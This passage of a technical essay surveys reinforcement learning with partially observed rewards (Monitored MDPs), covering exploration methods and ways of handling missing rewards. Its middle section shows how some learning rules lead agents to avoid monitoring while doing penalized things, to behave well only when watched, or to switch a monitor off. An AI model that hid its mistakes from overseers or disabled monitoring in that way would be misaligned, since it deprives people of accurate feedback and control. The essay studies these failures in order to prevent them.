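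Some differences in reward are too small to be worth detecting. Tucker and colleagues calculate that about 8 log(2T/δ)/Δ² observations are enough to distinguish two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ, where T is the number of rounds and δ the accepted chance of error. Choosing the worse action in every round loses TΔ. With 10,000 rounds, a cost c of 0.2 per observation and a 5% chance of error, the cost of these observations equals that loss at Δ ≈ 0.13. For a smaller difference, observing might cost more than it could save. In the worst case, the total loss from not knowing the rewards, including the cost of observing, must grow at least as fast as c^(1/3) T^(2/3), whereas in an ordinary bandit problem it need only grow as fast as T^(1/2).

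The clean split into two phases is a result about bandits, and a Mon-MDP is more complicated. The agent may have to walk to a button, or pass through states whose rewards aren't worth observing to reach one whose reward is. It can also learn how the environment moves without seeing any rewards. Krueger and colleagues point out that it is sometimes best to learn the transitions first and use them to decide which rewards to observe. An agent in a Mon-MDP may therefore have good reason to leave the monitor off at first. But it still has to observe rewards early enough to use what it learns, and once it has learned enough, a negative monitor reward gives it the same reason as an informed agent to switch the monitor off.

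### A monitor that works only part of the time

Suppose the monitor in the example responds to a request with probability ρ and otherwise returns ⊥, and the agent loses c either way. Whether the monitor responds doesn't depend on the reward, so ⊥ leaves the agent's belief at p. If asking was worthwhile on the first step, it is still worthwhile on the next. The agent therefore chooses between never asking and asking until a report arrives.

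Let W be the value of asking until a report arrives. With p = 0.4 and γ = 0.9,

W = −0.2 − c + ρ × 3.6 + (1 − ρ) × 0.9 W

The 3.6 is the value of the answer, 0.4 × 9, and the last term covers the case in which no report comes and the agent starts again one step later. Solving for W gives

W = (3.6ρ − 0.2 − c) / (0.1 + 0.9ρ)

If each request reduces the agent's reward by 0.2, W is 3.2 for a perfect monitor, 2.5 for one that works half the time and 1.1 for one that works a fifth of the time. W falls to zero when the monitor works 11% of the time (ρ = 0.11). If the monitor responds only 5% of the time, the agent needs twenty requests on average to get a response, and on each one it expects to lose 0.2 from the risky action as well as the 0.2 for asking. W is −1.5 in this case, so the agent should stay with the safe action and never ask.

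A more patient agent would find this monitor worth using. At γ = 0.99 the answer is worth eleven times as much, and W is 26.6 at ρ = 0.05, compared with 39.2 for a perfect monitor. Kazemipour and colleagues used the same γ and ρ in their hardest button monitor. They also proved an upper bound, proportional to 1/ρ, on the number of steps in which their learner does noticeably worse than it should. They show in a simpler bandit problem that this dependence is essentially unavoidable.

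### Why optimism never presses the button

Computing the value of information exactly is impractical in all but the smallest tasks, because the agent would have to plan over everything it might come to believe. Most learning algorithms use a shortcut instead. One of the best known is optimism, where the agent starts with estimates that are too high and always takes the action with the highest estimate. If the reward is lower than expected, the estimate falls and the agent tries something else. It stops exploring when its optimistic estimates for the alternatives are no better than what it already gets.

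This works well when the agent can see its rewards. Parisi and colleagues show how it fails when the agent cannot, using the corridor with the small coin on the left and the large one far to the right. The agent sees a coin's value only if it has pressed the button, which brings a monitor reward of −1 per step.

For example, suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and is one step away, while the large coin is worth 1 and is eight steps away. The monitor starts OFF, and the button is in the starting cell and takes one step to press. The agent starts with an estimate of 1 for each coin, and γ = 0.99.

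| Plan | Optimistic estimate | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Go left without pressing | 1 | 0.1 |
| Go right without pressing | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Press, then go left | 0 | −0.89 |
| Press, then go right | −6.73 | −6.73 |

The agent goes left, collects 0.1 and sees ⊥. Nothing it observed contradicts its estimate of 1, so it goes left in every later episode. It never tries the better plan, going right without pressing, because it ranks that plan second.

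Whatever the agent believes the coins are worth, it can collect the same coin without pressing the button and avoid the monitoring penalty. An agent that always follows its best plan therefore never presses, and raising or lowering its estimates doesn't change this.

Pressing would still be worthwhile in the long run. In two monitored episodes, one in each direction, the agent would learn what both coins are worth. It would get about 7.8 less reward over those episodes than if it had collected the small coin twice. It would then get 0.83 more per episode by going right than by going left, so it would make up the loss after ten more episodes.

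Making more rewards visible doesn't solve the problem either. Parisi and colleagues consider a variant in which every empty cell has a visible negative reward that grows with the distance from the large coin. The penalties therefore shrink as the agent moves right, towards the large coin. The optimistic agent still takes the small coin on the left, because it assigns both coins the same value and the left one ends the penalties sooner.

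Schulze and Evans argue that an optimistic agent will never give up reward in order to observe its rewards. An optimal agent in a known MDP never does this, because it has nothing to learn. An optimistic agent plans as if its optimistic MDP were the true one, even when that MDP is wrong, so it never does this either.

The argument also covers Thompson sampling, a popular alternative in which the agent draws one possible MDP at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. In the example with p = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, an optimistic agent assumes the risky action's reward is +1 and takes that action forever with the monitor off, for an expected return of −2. A Thompson sampler that redraws on each step also leaves the monitor off but takes the risky action only 40% of the time, for an expected return of −0.8. Both do worse than an agent that never tries the risky action, and much worse than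 one that switches the monitor on once to learn the reward.

Random exploration only partly solves the problem. An ε-greedy Q-learner sometimes requests the reward at random, but it soon learns that a request lowers an action's value by exactly the request penalty. From then on it requests the reward only on random steps, which become rarer as ε shrinks, whether or not it has observed enough rewards.

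Optimism can fail even when the agent sees the reward of every action it takes. In *The End of Optimism?* (2016), Lattimore and Szepesvári construct a bandit with three actions whose average rewards depend on two hidden numbers, u and v. In one version, the average rewards are u, v and 0.99u + 0.02v, with u = 1 and v = 0, so the three actions average 1, 0 and 0.99. Because rewards are noisy, an agent that tries only the first and third actions needs a very long time to tell which is better. The second action reveals v directly, which lets the agent work out whether the third could be better than the first. Using the second action reduces the unavoidable long-run loss by a factor of 25, but an optimistic agent soon stops choosing it because its reward is clearly the lowest. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that no algorithm based on optimism or Thompson sampling reaches the best possible rate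 in problems of this kind.

### Directed Exploration-Exploitation

The algorithm that Parisi and colleagues propose in *Beyond Optimism* doesn't try to calculate what a report is worth. It makes the agent try every joint action in every joint state, including those with the monitor ON, and it keeps the rule for exploring separate from the estimates of reward. They call it Directed Exploration-Exploitation. On each step t:

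1. The agent looks up N(s, a), the number of times it has taken each joint action in each joint state, and makes the least-visited pair its goal. It breaks ties in a fixed order, so it keeps the same goal until it gets there.
2. It computes the ratio β = log t / N(goal). If β is above a threshold, 0.01 in the experiments, the agent explores. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value.
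3. If it is exploring, it heads for the goal using a separate table of values, the *successor-function* or S-function for that goal. Because the table is inaccurate at first, it sometimes makes a random move instead. In the experiments, the probability of a random move started at 1 and fell steadily to 0 over the course of training.
4. After the step it updates its tables. If it saw a reward, it adds it to the running average for that environment state and action. If it saw ⊥, it uses the running average in place of the missing reward when it updates the Q-values.

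The S-function estimates how often the agent will reach the goal pair, with later visits discounted. The agent learns it with the ordinary Q-learning update, except that the reward is replaced by 1 if the agent has just taken the goal action in the goal state and by 0 otherwise:

S(s, a) ← (1 − α) S(s, a) + α [ 1 or 0 + γ max S(s′, a′) ]

Because reaching the goal sooner is worth more, following the highest S-value takes the agent there quickly, and by the shortest route in a deterministic environment. The agent can always see whether it has reached its goal, so no monitor can hide the 1s and 0s that record this. The algorithm therefore avoids a vicious circle in which poor reward estimates lead to poor exploration, which leaves the estimates poor.

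In the corridor, the agent soon visits every pair with the monitor OFF. The least-visited pair is then one with the monitor ON, and the route to it includes the button. The agent presses the button even if its Q-values wrongly favour the left coin.

If the agent tries every pair regularly, N grows in proportion to t while log t grows much more slowly, so the ratio β falls towards zero and exploration fades. With a threshold of 0.01, an agent at step 40,000 stops exploring only if it has tried every pair at least about 1,060 times.

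The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any goal pair in at most D steps on average. If so, the agent tries every pair infinitely often, and the fraction of its time that it spends exploring shrinks to zero. The agent sets out for a pair only while its count is below log t divided by the threshold, so the number of trips grows like log t. Each trip takes at most D steps on average, and the total time grows like t. The expected fraction of exploring steps is therefore less than

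(number of pairs) × (D / t) × (log t / threshold + 1)

The Q-values then converge to the optimal ones, and the agent's behaviour converges to an optimal policy, if the monitor is truthful and shows each environment reward under at least one condition that the agent can reach.

This guarantee concerns the long run. With 24 pairs, D = 50 and a threshold of 0.01, for example, the expression above stays larger than 1, and so is uninformative, until about step 1.7 million. The agent also needs one S-function for each pair. A 6×6 grid with five moves and a choice of asking or not asking has 360 pairs, so its S-function tables have 129,600 entries in total. Parisi and colleagues suggest replacing the tables with a neural network for larger tasks, but they tested only small ones.

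### The experiments

Parisi and colleagues built eight small environments. In seven of them, the agent has to reach the large coin, usually with the small one nearby as a distraction. Some of these grids contain quicksand, where any action fails 90% of the time, or toxic clouds with a reward of −0.1 or −10. The eighth environment is River Swim. The researchers combined each one with full visibility and with five monitors, which makes 48 test cases, and gave the agent more training steps with the harder monitors:

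| Monitor | When the agent sees the reward | Monitor reward | Training steps compared with full visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Always if it is zero, otherwise half the time | None | Same |
| Ask | When it asks | −0.2 per request | 3 times |
| Button | While the monitor is ON | −0.2 per step ON, and −2 for finishing ON | 2 times |
| Many experts | When it asks the one expert of four who is available | −0.2 for asking that expert, +0.001 for asking another | 10 times |
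| Level Up | At the top level, which it reaches by a correct sequence of monitor actions | −0.2 for every monitor action except NO-OP | 20 times |

The researchers compared Directed Exploration-Exploitation with five other ways of exploring. One was pure optimism. The other four made some moves at random, with the same falling probability. One of them was plain ε-greedy exploration, another added a small reward for rarely tried actions, and a third added a bonus based on how seldom the agent had tried an action in the current state. The fourth looked further ahead, favouring actions that lead to rarely visited parts of the environment. All six methods used Q-learning and filled in missing rewards with the same kind of running average. The researchers ran each method 100 times with different random seeds, pausing at 1,000 points during training to test the policy that always takes the action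 with the highest Q-value.

Directed Exploration-Exploitation was the only method that found the optimal policy in the large majority of runs across all the environments and monitors. Optimism did as well as possible when the environment was deterministic and every reward was visible. It started to fail when the Random monitor hid some of the rewards, even though that monitor imposes no penalty and requires no decisions from the agent. The other four methods did better with the Random monitor but often settled on poor policies with the harder ones. The exception was River Swim, where Directed Exploration-Exploitation was no worse than the others but not significantly better. The current there moves the agent randomly, which makes learning harder for every method.

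The counts of observed rewards support the explanation. In the 6×6 grid with the Ask monitor, the new agent saw about 7,500 rewards in 15,000 steps, far more than the others, because it tried every action about as often with a request as without one. In one run on River Swim with the Button monitor, the new agent tried every pair between 374 and 3,425 times in 40,000 steps. The other agents rarely tried most pairs with the monitor ON, and never tried some.

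The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the new agent's Q-values started at −10 in every environment, while the others' started at 1, or at 50 in River Swim. Parisi and colleagues also tried starting all the others except pure optimism at −10, but those agents performed significantly worse because they tended to settle for the small coin.

A more important limit is that the tests measured what the agent had learned, but not how much reward it gave up while learning. In the 6×6 grid, the agent lost about 1,500 in monitor rewards by making those 7,500 requests. An agent that knew the way from the start would need 11 steps per episode and could have earned only about 1,360 in the same 15,000 steps. None of the grid's 180 environment rewards is random, so the agent could have learned them all by observing each one once, for a total penalty of 36. Directed Exploration-Exploitation observes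 enough rewards because it ignores the penalty when it explores. It would explore in the same way if the penalty were 100 per request, or if the reward it asked to see could not affect any decision. The experiments also did not show the agent observing early and then switching the monitor off, because β never fell below the threshold during training and the agent was still exploring at the end.

In 2025, Kazemipour and colleagues reported that a model-based learner did significantly better than this method in 43 of the same 48 test cases and about equally well in the other five.

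## How do agents that misread missing rewards come to avoid or seek monitoring?

Even an agent that explores well has to handle steps where no report comes. Q-learning needs a numerical reward for each update, so whoever writes the learning algorithm has to decide what to do when the reward is missing (⊥). The two obvious choices are to put in a zero or skip the update. Each changes how the agent behaves towards the monitor, although both look harmless.

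### Reading ⊥ as zero

Parisi and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states in a row, A, B and C, between which the agent moves back and forth indefinitely. Moving between A and B earns a reward of −10 in one direction and +2 in the other, and moving between B and C earns −1 and +1. On every move, the agent can ask to be monitored without penalty. If it doesn't ask, it sees ⊥ instead of the reward.

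The better loop is the one between B and C, where the rewards cancel out. An agent that treats ⊥ as 0 comes to a different conclusion, because it can ask on the moves with positive rewards and not ask on the others:

| Loop | True reward per round trip | Apparent reward if ⊥ counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −10 + 2 = −8 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| B and C | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The agent therefore goes back and forth between A and B. After 25 round trips, its apparent total reward is +50 and its true total reward is −200.

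More data won't correct this, because the agent's Q-table has separate entries for making the bad move with and without monitoring. Even if the agent has asked for monitoring on that move many times and seen −10 each time, the −10 only updates the entry with monitoring. The entry without monitoring gets a 0 on every visit, so further training makes the agent settle more firmly on the wrong loop.

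### A threshold for asking

The example follows a general rule, which is easy to derive for a monitor that always answers and that the agent can call on for one step at a time. Suppose the agent replaces ⊥ with a fixed number v, and a request costs c, so that r^m = −c. The agent is about to take some environment action, and V(s′) is the value it assigns to the state that comes next. Its two options are worth

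ask: r^e − c + γ V(s′)

don't ask: v + γ V(s′)

The request doesn't affect where the agent ends up, so the last term is the same in both lines and drops out. The agent asks exactly when

r^e − c > v

If the environment reward is partly random, r^e here stands for its average, since the agent has to decide before the reward arrives whether to ask.

With v = 0, the agent asks for monitoring only when it expects a reward larger than the penalty for asking, so it avoids monitoring when it expects to be penalized. A household robot that learned this way would call its owner over to watch it put away the last clean dish, but would carry the full bucket, which it might spill, across the room while nobody was looking.

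The rule also describes how the agent misjudges its environment. Since the agent always takes the better of the two options, each environment action appears to earn max(r^e − c, v), which is never less than v. If v = 0 and c = 0.2, then spilling a cup of water, flooding the kitchen and standing still all appear to earn 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

An unreliable monitor raises the reward threshold for asking. If the monitor answers a request with probability ρ, regardless of the size of the reward, an agent that asks receives r^e with probability ρ and v otherwise, and loses c either way. It therefore asks only if r^e > v + c/ρ. With v = 0, c = 0.2 and a monitor that answers half the time, the agent asks only if the reward is above 0.4. If the monitor answers less than a fifth of the time, the agent won't ask even for a reward of +1.

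Could a better choice of v solve the problem? Parisi and colleagues tried −10, 0 and 1 on their three grids, and none of the values led to an optimal policy on any of them. The threshold rule accounts for what they saw:

| Value given to ⊥ | The agent asks where r^e is above | Behaviour in the grids |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −9.8 | Always seeks monitoring |
| 0 | 0.2 | Seeks monitoring for the goal and not for penalty cells |
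| 1 | 1.2, which no reward reaches | Never seeks monitoring and never goes to the goal |

In the last row, every unmonitored step appears to earn 1, so at γ = 0.99 an endless run of such steps would be worth 100. Reaching the goal would end the run, so the agent wanders instead. In the Button grid, if the monitor is ON, the agent avoids the penalty cells on its way to the button and switches the monitor OFF. It then wanders around the grid without avoiding those cells.

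No fixed value v for missing rewards can work, even in the Simple grid, where the optimal policy goes to the goal and never asks for monitoring. The agent skips the request on the final step, where r^e = 1, only if v is at least 0.8. But it goes to the goal promptly only if v is at most about 0.008, because with a higher v it gains more from an extra unmonitored step than it loses by reaching the goal a step later.

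### Five ways of handling ⊥ on the grids

Replacing ⊥ with 0 was one of five variants of Q-learning that Parisi and colleagues compared on the Simple, Penalty and Button grids. The variants were:

- **⊥ = 0:** the agent treats a missing reward as zero.
- **Ignore:** the agent makes no update on steps where it sees ⊥.
- **Joint:** the agent keeps one table of Q-values for environment rewards and another for monitor rewards, and picks the joint action with the highest sum.
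- **Sequential:** the agent keeps the same two tables, but picks its environment action from the environment table and only then picks a monitor action to go with it.
- **Reward model:** the agent keeps a running average of the rewards it has seen for each environment state and action, and uses that average in its updates.

Each run lasted 10,000 steps with γ = 0.99. All Q-values started at −10, and the chance of a random move fell steadily from 1 to 0. The researchers ran each variant 100 times on each grid, and in all 100 runs it arrived at the same kind of policy:

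| Variant | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ = 0 | Asks on the step to the goal | Walks over penalty cells without asking, then asks on the step to the goal | Walks over penalty cells, presses the button, then goes to the goal |
| Ignore | Asks on every step | Asks on every step | Goes to the goal without pressing the button if the monitor is ON, and moves at random if it is OFF |
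| Joint | Optimal | Optimal | Walks into a wall in the starting cell if the monitor is ON |
| Sequential | Optimal | Optimal | Goes to the goal but never switches the monitor OFF |
| Reward model | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

The layout of the grid helps explain these results. The goal is in the top-right cell, two moves from the start, with a penalty cell in between. The safe route takes six moves and goes down the left side, along the bottom and up the right side. It passes through the cell with the button.

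Treating a missing reward (⊥) as 0 does little harm in the Simple grid, where the agent only wastes one request, but it is very harmful in the Penalty grid. There, the agent expects 0.8 for a monitored arrival at the goal, which after discounting is worth 0.79 by the short route and 0.76 by the safe one. Because the penalty cell on the short route appears to give a reward of 0, the agent takes that route and incurs a penalty of 10 for an apparent gain of 0.03.

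In the Button grid, the agent can't ask for monitoring for just one step. If it goes straight to the goal with the monitor OFF, reaching the goal appears to earn nothing, so the apparent return is 0. If it first goes to the button and switches the monitor ON, it loses some reward for two monitored steps but sees the +1, for an apparent return of about 0.56. The agent therefore takes the detour so that it is monitored when it reaches the goal. On the way to the button, it doesn't avoid the penalty cells, because the monitor is still OFF.

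An agent that **ignores** missing rewards skips the update when it doesn't see the reward, so it learns only from complete information. The entries for unmonitored actions stay at −10, while those for monitored actions rise to more realistic values. The monitored actions therefore always look better. The agent learns to avoid the penalty cells, but it also asks for monitoring on all six steps of the safe route, which lowers its return from 0.95 to −0.22.

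In the Button grid, the agent's value estimates for the OFF state all stay at −10. When the monitor is ON, the agent won't press the button, because that would lead to this low-valued state. When the monitor is OFF, all four moves have the same estimated value, so the agent picks among them at random.

In this variant, the designer's initial value for the table entries acts as a hidden v. Parisi and colleagues also tried starting all the entries at 1. The unmonitored entries then stayed at 1, above anything the agent could learn from monitored steps, so the agent never asked for monitoring and moved at random indefinitely. The initial value, which designers usually choose to help exploration, determined whether the agent always sought monitoring or always avoided it.

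The environment table in the **Joint** variant doesn't include the monitor state or the monitor action. A penalty seen while monitored therefore also counts against the same move when unmonitored, and the agent avoids penalty cells in both conditions. The monitor table causes no trouble in the Simple and Penalty grids either. The agent can make any move without asking and get a monitor reward of 0, so the best monitor value is 0 for every move.

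In the Button grid the two tables conflict when the monitor is ON, because the monitor table leaves out the −10 penalty. The entries for the starting cell are roughly these:

| Move | Environment table | Monitor table | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOWN, along the safe route | 0.95 | −0.79 | 0.16 |
| UP or LEFT, into a wall | 0.94 | −0.59 | 0.35 |
| RIGHT, over the penalty cell | −9.0 | −0.40 | −9.4 |

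Going right ends the episode after two monitored steps. Bumping into a wall first makes it three, and going down first makes it four, because the agent would have to come back up. A bump therefore adds one fewer monitored step than going down, and it delays the goal by only one step, which lowers the return by 0.01. The 0.94 is based on the agent taking the safe route next, and the −0.59 is based on it taking the short one. After the bump, the agent is in the same cell with the same entries, so it bumps again and keeps doing so until the episode ends after 50 steps, with a return of about −7.9.

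The same flaw appears when monitor rewards are positive. In the N-Monitor test case, the agent gets 0.001 for asking a monitor that is off, and the joint variant never found the optimal policy in 100 runs. Collecting that bonus forever is worth 0.1 in the monitor table, while delaying the goal by a step or two lowers the value in the environment table by only 0.01 or 0.02. An agent that evaluated whole plans would recognize that it can't stay forever and also reach the goal soon.

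The sequential agent chooses its environment action first, which removes the conflict, and it goes down along the safe route. At the button's cell, going up towards the goal has the higher value in the environment table, because pressing the button means bumping into a wall and arriving one step later. Pressing would have the higher value in the monitor table, but the agent consults that table only for monitor actions, and the Button grid has none except NO-OP. The agent therefore walks past the button and leaves the monitor on.

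This is a much smaller mistake than walking into a wall for 50 steps. If the monitor starts ON, the agent's return for the episode is −0.22, compared with −0.04 for the optimal policy. If it starts OFF, the agent does everything right.

**Reward model.** This agent fills each gap with what it has seen before. If its average for the penalty cell is −10, it uses −10 whether or not it asked on this particular step. In terms of the threshold rule, v is no longer fixed but equals r^e for the action in question, and the condition for asking becomes

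r^e − c > r^e

This is never true if asking is penalized. Only the monitor reward, not the environment reward, now affects whether the agent asks. Bad actions look equally bad whether or not the agent is monitored, so it gains nothing by hiding them. The agent also has a single Q-table for the sum of both rewards, so it avoids the conflict that makes the joint variant fail, and it presses the button when doing so increases that sum.

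Learning this way takes somewhat longer than learning with every reward in view. Parisi and colleagues compared the reward-model agent with an "oracle", a Q-learner that incurs the same monitor rewards but always sees the environment reward:

| Average steps to an optimal policy | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 97 | 353 | 612 |
| Reward model | 160 | 445 | 662 |
| Oracle, noisy rewards | 6,703 | 5,686 | 5,640 |
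| Reward model, noisy rewards | 10,790 | 9,793 | 11,312 |

On the Button grid, the reward-model agent needed about 8% more steps than the oracle when rewards had no noise and about twice as many when they did. The noise was small, with a standard deviation of 0.05, but an agent has to see a noisy reward many times to estimate its average accurately. On the three harder test cases, the reward-model agent found an optimal policy in at least 97 of 100 runs, both with and without noise.

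### The same comparison with neural networks

A 3×3 grid is small enough that every state has its own row in a table. In larger tasks, the agent has to estimate values for states it has never visited, so it might not make the same mistakes. Mohammedalamen and Bowling repeated part of the comparison with neural networks, using their plant-watering robot.

The robot is on a 10×10 grid with eight plants, whose positions change with every episode. It can move in four directions, water, or stay still. A plant is fully dry, partially dry or wet, and all eight start fully dry. Watering a fully or partially dry plant earns +1 and makes it one level wetter. Watering a wet plant earns −1, and watering the bare floor earns −0.2. On each step there is a 5% chance that a random plant becomes one level drier. An episode lasts 100 steps.

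The "binary" monitor works like the one in the Simple grid and gives the same monitor reward of −0.2 per request, so the best policy is to make no requests. The researchers calculated that a table for this task would need more than 10²¹ states, so they used a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the robot's observations as input and outputs a Q-value for each joint action.

The researchers compared three of the five methods: ⊥ = 0, ignore and a reward model. The reward model was a second neural network, trained only on the steps where the robot had seen a reward. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of exploration for each method, and ran each for 10 million steps with 10 random seeds.

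The reward-model agent soon stopped asking, and its return came close to the best possible. The other two methods learned worse policies. With ⊥ = 0, the agent learned to ask all the time, while with ignore it asked only when watering.

As in the small grids, the reward model succeeded and the other two methods failed, but those two failed differently than they had there. With v = 0 and c = 0.2, the threshold rule predicts that the ⊥ = 0 agent will ask only when it waters a dry plant, since no other action earns more than 0.2. In the experiment, the agent asked on every kind of step, including moves that earn nothing. The ignore agent, which had asked on every step in the small grids, behaved much as the rule predicts for ⊥ = 0.

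We should expect some departure from the rule, because it assumes that the agent has the correct value for each option. The two options differ by only 0.2 on an ordinary move, while returns in this task are around 10, and a network could easily get such a small difference wrong. It might also extend the large advantage of asking while watering to the moves just before. The explanation for the ignore agent in the small grids does not apply directly either. A table entry that gets no updates stays the same, but a network's estimates for unmonitored actions shift whenever it trains on the monitored ones, because they share most of their weights.

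The scores are puzzling, however. An agent that asks on all 100 steps loses 20 in monitor rewards per episode. Perfect watering earns about 21 at most, with 16 for bringing eight fully dry plants to wet and about 5 for plants that dry out again. An agent that always asks should therefore score close to zero at best. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling tuned the methods, they measured the area under each training curve. The best results were 20.0 for the reward model, 14.3 for ⊥ = 0 and −0.9 for ignore. A score of 14.3 is hard to reconcile with constant requests, and −0.9 is surprisingly low for an agent that asks only when watering.

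The scores would fit the threshold rule and the results from the small grids better if the ignore agent were the one asking all the time. Two labels may have been swapped somewhere, though the 2025 preprint by Mohammedalamen and Bowling describes the frequencies the same way as the 2026 article. The ignore agent may also have scored badly for other reasons, such as poor watering. The code is public, so a rerun that logs the requests could settle the question. Until then, the experiment is good evidence that the reward model works better than the alternatives in a larger task, but weak evidence about which mistake leads to which behaviour.

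Another test by the same researchers agrees more closely with the rule. In this version, monitoring is free and automatic in the left half of the room and absent in the right half. The ⊥ = 0 agent watered only the plants on the left and frequently spilled water on the floor. One would expect this if every action in the right half appears to earn 0, because the agent then has no reason to water dry plants there or to avoid watering the floor.

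In longer runs with the binary monitor, even the reward-model agent started asking for monitoring again, and its performance dropped after about 6 million steps. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect a loss of plasticity, meaning that a network trained for a long time becomes less able to learn, but they regard the evidence as preliminary. If they are right, an agent's behaviour towards its monitor can change late in training for reasons unrelated to rewards.

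### Where the evasion comes from

In the small grids, all five variants faced the same environment, monitor and rewards. One variant concealed its penalties, another asked to be watched on every step, and the reward-model agent did neither. The variants differed only in how they used their value tables and handled ⊥, the missing reward. The evasion therefore comes from the learning rule and not from the optimal policy of the Mon-MDP.

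An optimal agent also avoids the monitor in these grids, because monitoring reduces its reward by 0.2, but it takes the safe route to the goal whether or not it is monitored. The ⊥ = 0 agent avoids the monitor because it treats a penalty it doesn't see as a reward of 0, and it walks over the penalty cell. In the Penalty grid, the two agents differ by only one request for monitoring, so an observer would have to look at what each does while unmonitored to tell them apart reliably.

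Setting r^m to zero everywhere also distinguishes an optimal agent from the ⊥ = 0 agent. The optimal agent gains nothing by hiding, but the ⊥ = 0 agent still hides, because it then asks for monitoring only when r^e > 0. In the example with A, B and C, r^m is zero from the start, so a monitoring penalty can't be what leads the agent to make its worst move unmonitored.

Rewarding the agent for being monitored doesn't repair the learning rule either. With a bonus b for each request, the agent that treats ⊥ as 0 asks to be monitored when r^e + b > 0, so b must exceed 10 for it to ask on a step that earns −10. But at γ = 0.99, a bonus above about 0.01 per step, roughly a thousandth of that, is already enough to make an agent put off the goal forever.

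These experiments show one way evasion can arise, but not that it is the usual way. An agent could also avoid its monitor because its designer penalized monitoring, or because the monitor can interfere with what the agent does, which the model doesn't allow. But when ⊥ = 0, evasion arises without a penalty for monitoring or a conflict of interest. Parisi and colleagues warn that an agent should not come to see damaging a sensor as a way to escape negative feedback. A badly chosen constant was enough to make the agent that counted ⊥ as 1 do something close to this. It switched the monitor off and then stopped avoiding the penalty cells.

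The reward model removes this incentive only for rewards that the agent has seen. If the agent has never been monitored on a penalty cell, the model's average for that cell is still the initial value the designer chose. If that value is 0, the agent will walk over the cell as readily as an agent that treats every ⊥ as zero.

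## When can the optimal policy be learned at all?

Q-learning with a reward model found the optimal policy on all three small grids, where an agent that explores enough eventually sees every reward. In other tasks, a reward may stay hidden whatever the agent does, or the agent may lose its monitor before learning much. Parisi and colleagues state three conditions meant to guarantee that some algorithm eventually reaches an optimal policy. They also classify Mon-MDPs by how much the agent could ever find out.

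### Three conditions

The conditions apply to Mon-MDPs with finitely many states and actions.

The Mon-MDP has to be *ergodic*, which here means that an agent that keeps exploring can get from any joint state to any other. A household robot that can fall down the cellar stairs and can't climb back up breaks this condition. In the small grids, each new episode restores whatever the last one used up. For example, the Limited-Time monitor is ON again at the start of each episode. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) instead applies the word "ergodic" to Markov chains, the random sequences of states that arise once the policy is fixed. The condition here is closer to what Parisi and colleagues call a *communicating* MDP in *Beyond Optimism*, where for any two states some policy leads from one to the other with positive probability.

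The monitor function must also be ergodic, meaning that an agent that keeps exploring will see the reward for every environment state and action again and again, though not necessarily in every monitor state. Kazemipour and colleagues consider this too strict for real tasks, because sensors may cover only part of a building and a supervisor may never be available in the evening. If a robot puts out the bins only at night, when its owner is always asleep, it never learns how well it does this chore.

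Finally, the monitor has to be truthful. A soil sensor whose corroded probe reports every plant as dry breaks this condition, because the robot gets rewarded for watering plants that are already soaked.

### Why the reward model converges

The proof uses Q-learning with a reward model. The agent keeps a count N and an average R for every environment state and action, and a Q-value for every joint state and joint action. If the monitor shows a number, the agent first updates the count and then the average:

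N(s^e, a^e) ← N(s^e, a^e) + 1

R(s^e, a^e) ← [ (N(s^e, a^e) − 1) R(s^e, a^e) + r̂^e ] / N(s^e, a^e)

If the monitor returns ⊥, the agent leaves both alone. In either case it then updates the Q-value:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ R(s^e, a^e) + r^m + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Suppose two earlier reports averaged 0.5 and the third is 1. The new average is (2 × 0.5 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, and the agent uses 0.67 in the Q-update rather than the 1 it just saw. If its next visit returns ⊥, the agent uses 0.67 again.

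The proof also needs two assumptions about how the agent learns. Its exploration must be *greedy in the limit with infinite exploration* (GLIE), which means that the agent tries every action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, but in the long run takes the action with the highest Q-value. The learning rates α must satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, which require that the rates for each entry sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Setting α = 1/n on the nth update of an entry meets both conditions.

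The argument has four steps:

1. The agent keeps exploring and can always get from one joint state to another, so it takes every joint action in every joint state infinitely often. Because of the visibility condition, it also sees a reward for every environment state and action infinitely often. Because the monitor is truthful, each number it sees is the true reward.
2. Each average R(s^e, a^e) therefore converges to the true mean reward.
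3. The return is a sum, so its expected value depends only on the mean rewards. As R approaches the true means, the optimal Q-values computed from R approach the true ones. If every entry of R is within e of the truth, these Q-values are wrong by at most e/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the rewards becomes an error of at most 0.1 in the Q-values.
4. The update is then, in the limit, ordinary Q-learning with the correct mean rewards, which converges to the optimal Q-values. An agent that acts greedily on those values behaves optimally.

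Parisi and colleagues justify the second step with the central limit theorem, but it needs the law of large numbers, by which the average of independent draws converges to their mean. The theorem being proved still holds. The central limit theorem describes how the remaining error is distributed. If the noise in a reward has a standard deviation of 0.05, the typical error is about 0.005 after 100 reports and 0.0005 after 10,000.

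A gap in the same step is more serious. The average converges to the true mean only if the rewards the agent sees are a fair sample of all the rewards, and a truthful monitor can still be selective. Suppose a robot can sweep or cook, and sweeping always earns 0.5. Consider two homes:

- In one home, cooking earns +1 or −1 with equal chance. The owner reports every +1, keeps quiet about every −1, and reports half of the 0.5s.
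- In the other home, cooking always earns +1. The owner reports half of all rewards, at random.

The robot has the same experience in both homes. When it cooks, it sees +1 half the time and ⊥ otherwise. When it sweeps, it sees 0.5 half the time and ⊥ otherwise. All three conditions hold in both homes, but sweeping is better in the home with the selective owner and cooking is better in the other. No algorithm can be sure of finding the better chore in both, so the three conditions as worded are not quite sufficient.

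Kazemipour and colleagues close this gap in their own definitions by also requiring that the rewards the agent sees for each state and action average to the true mean. Statisticians call data "not missing at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (2025), which deals with missing states rather than missing rewards, calls this the most challenging case. The problem doesn't arise when each reward is a fixed number, or in any of the original paper's six test cases.

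### How much longer it takes

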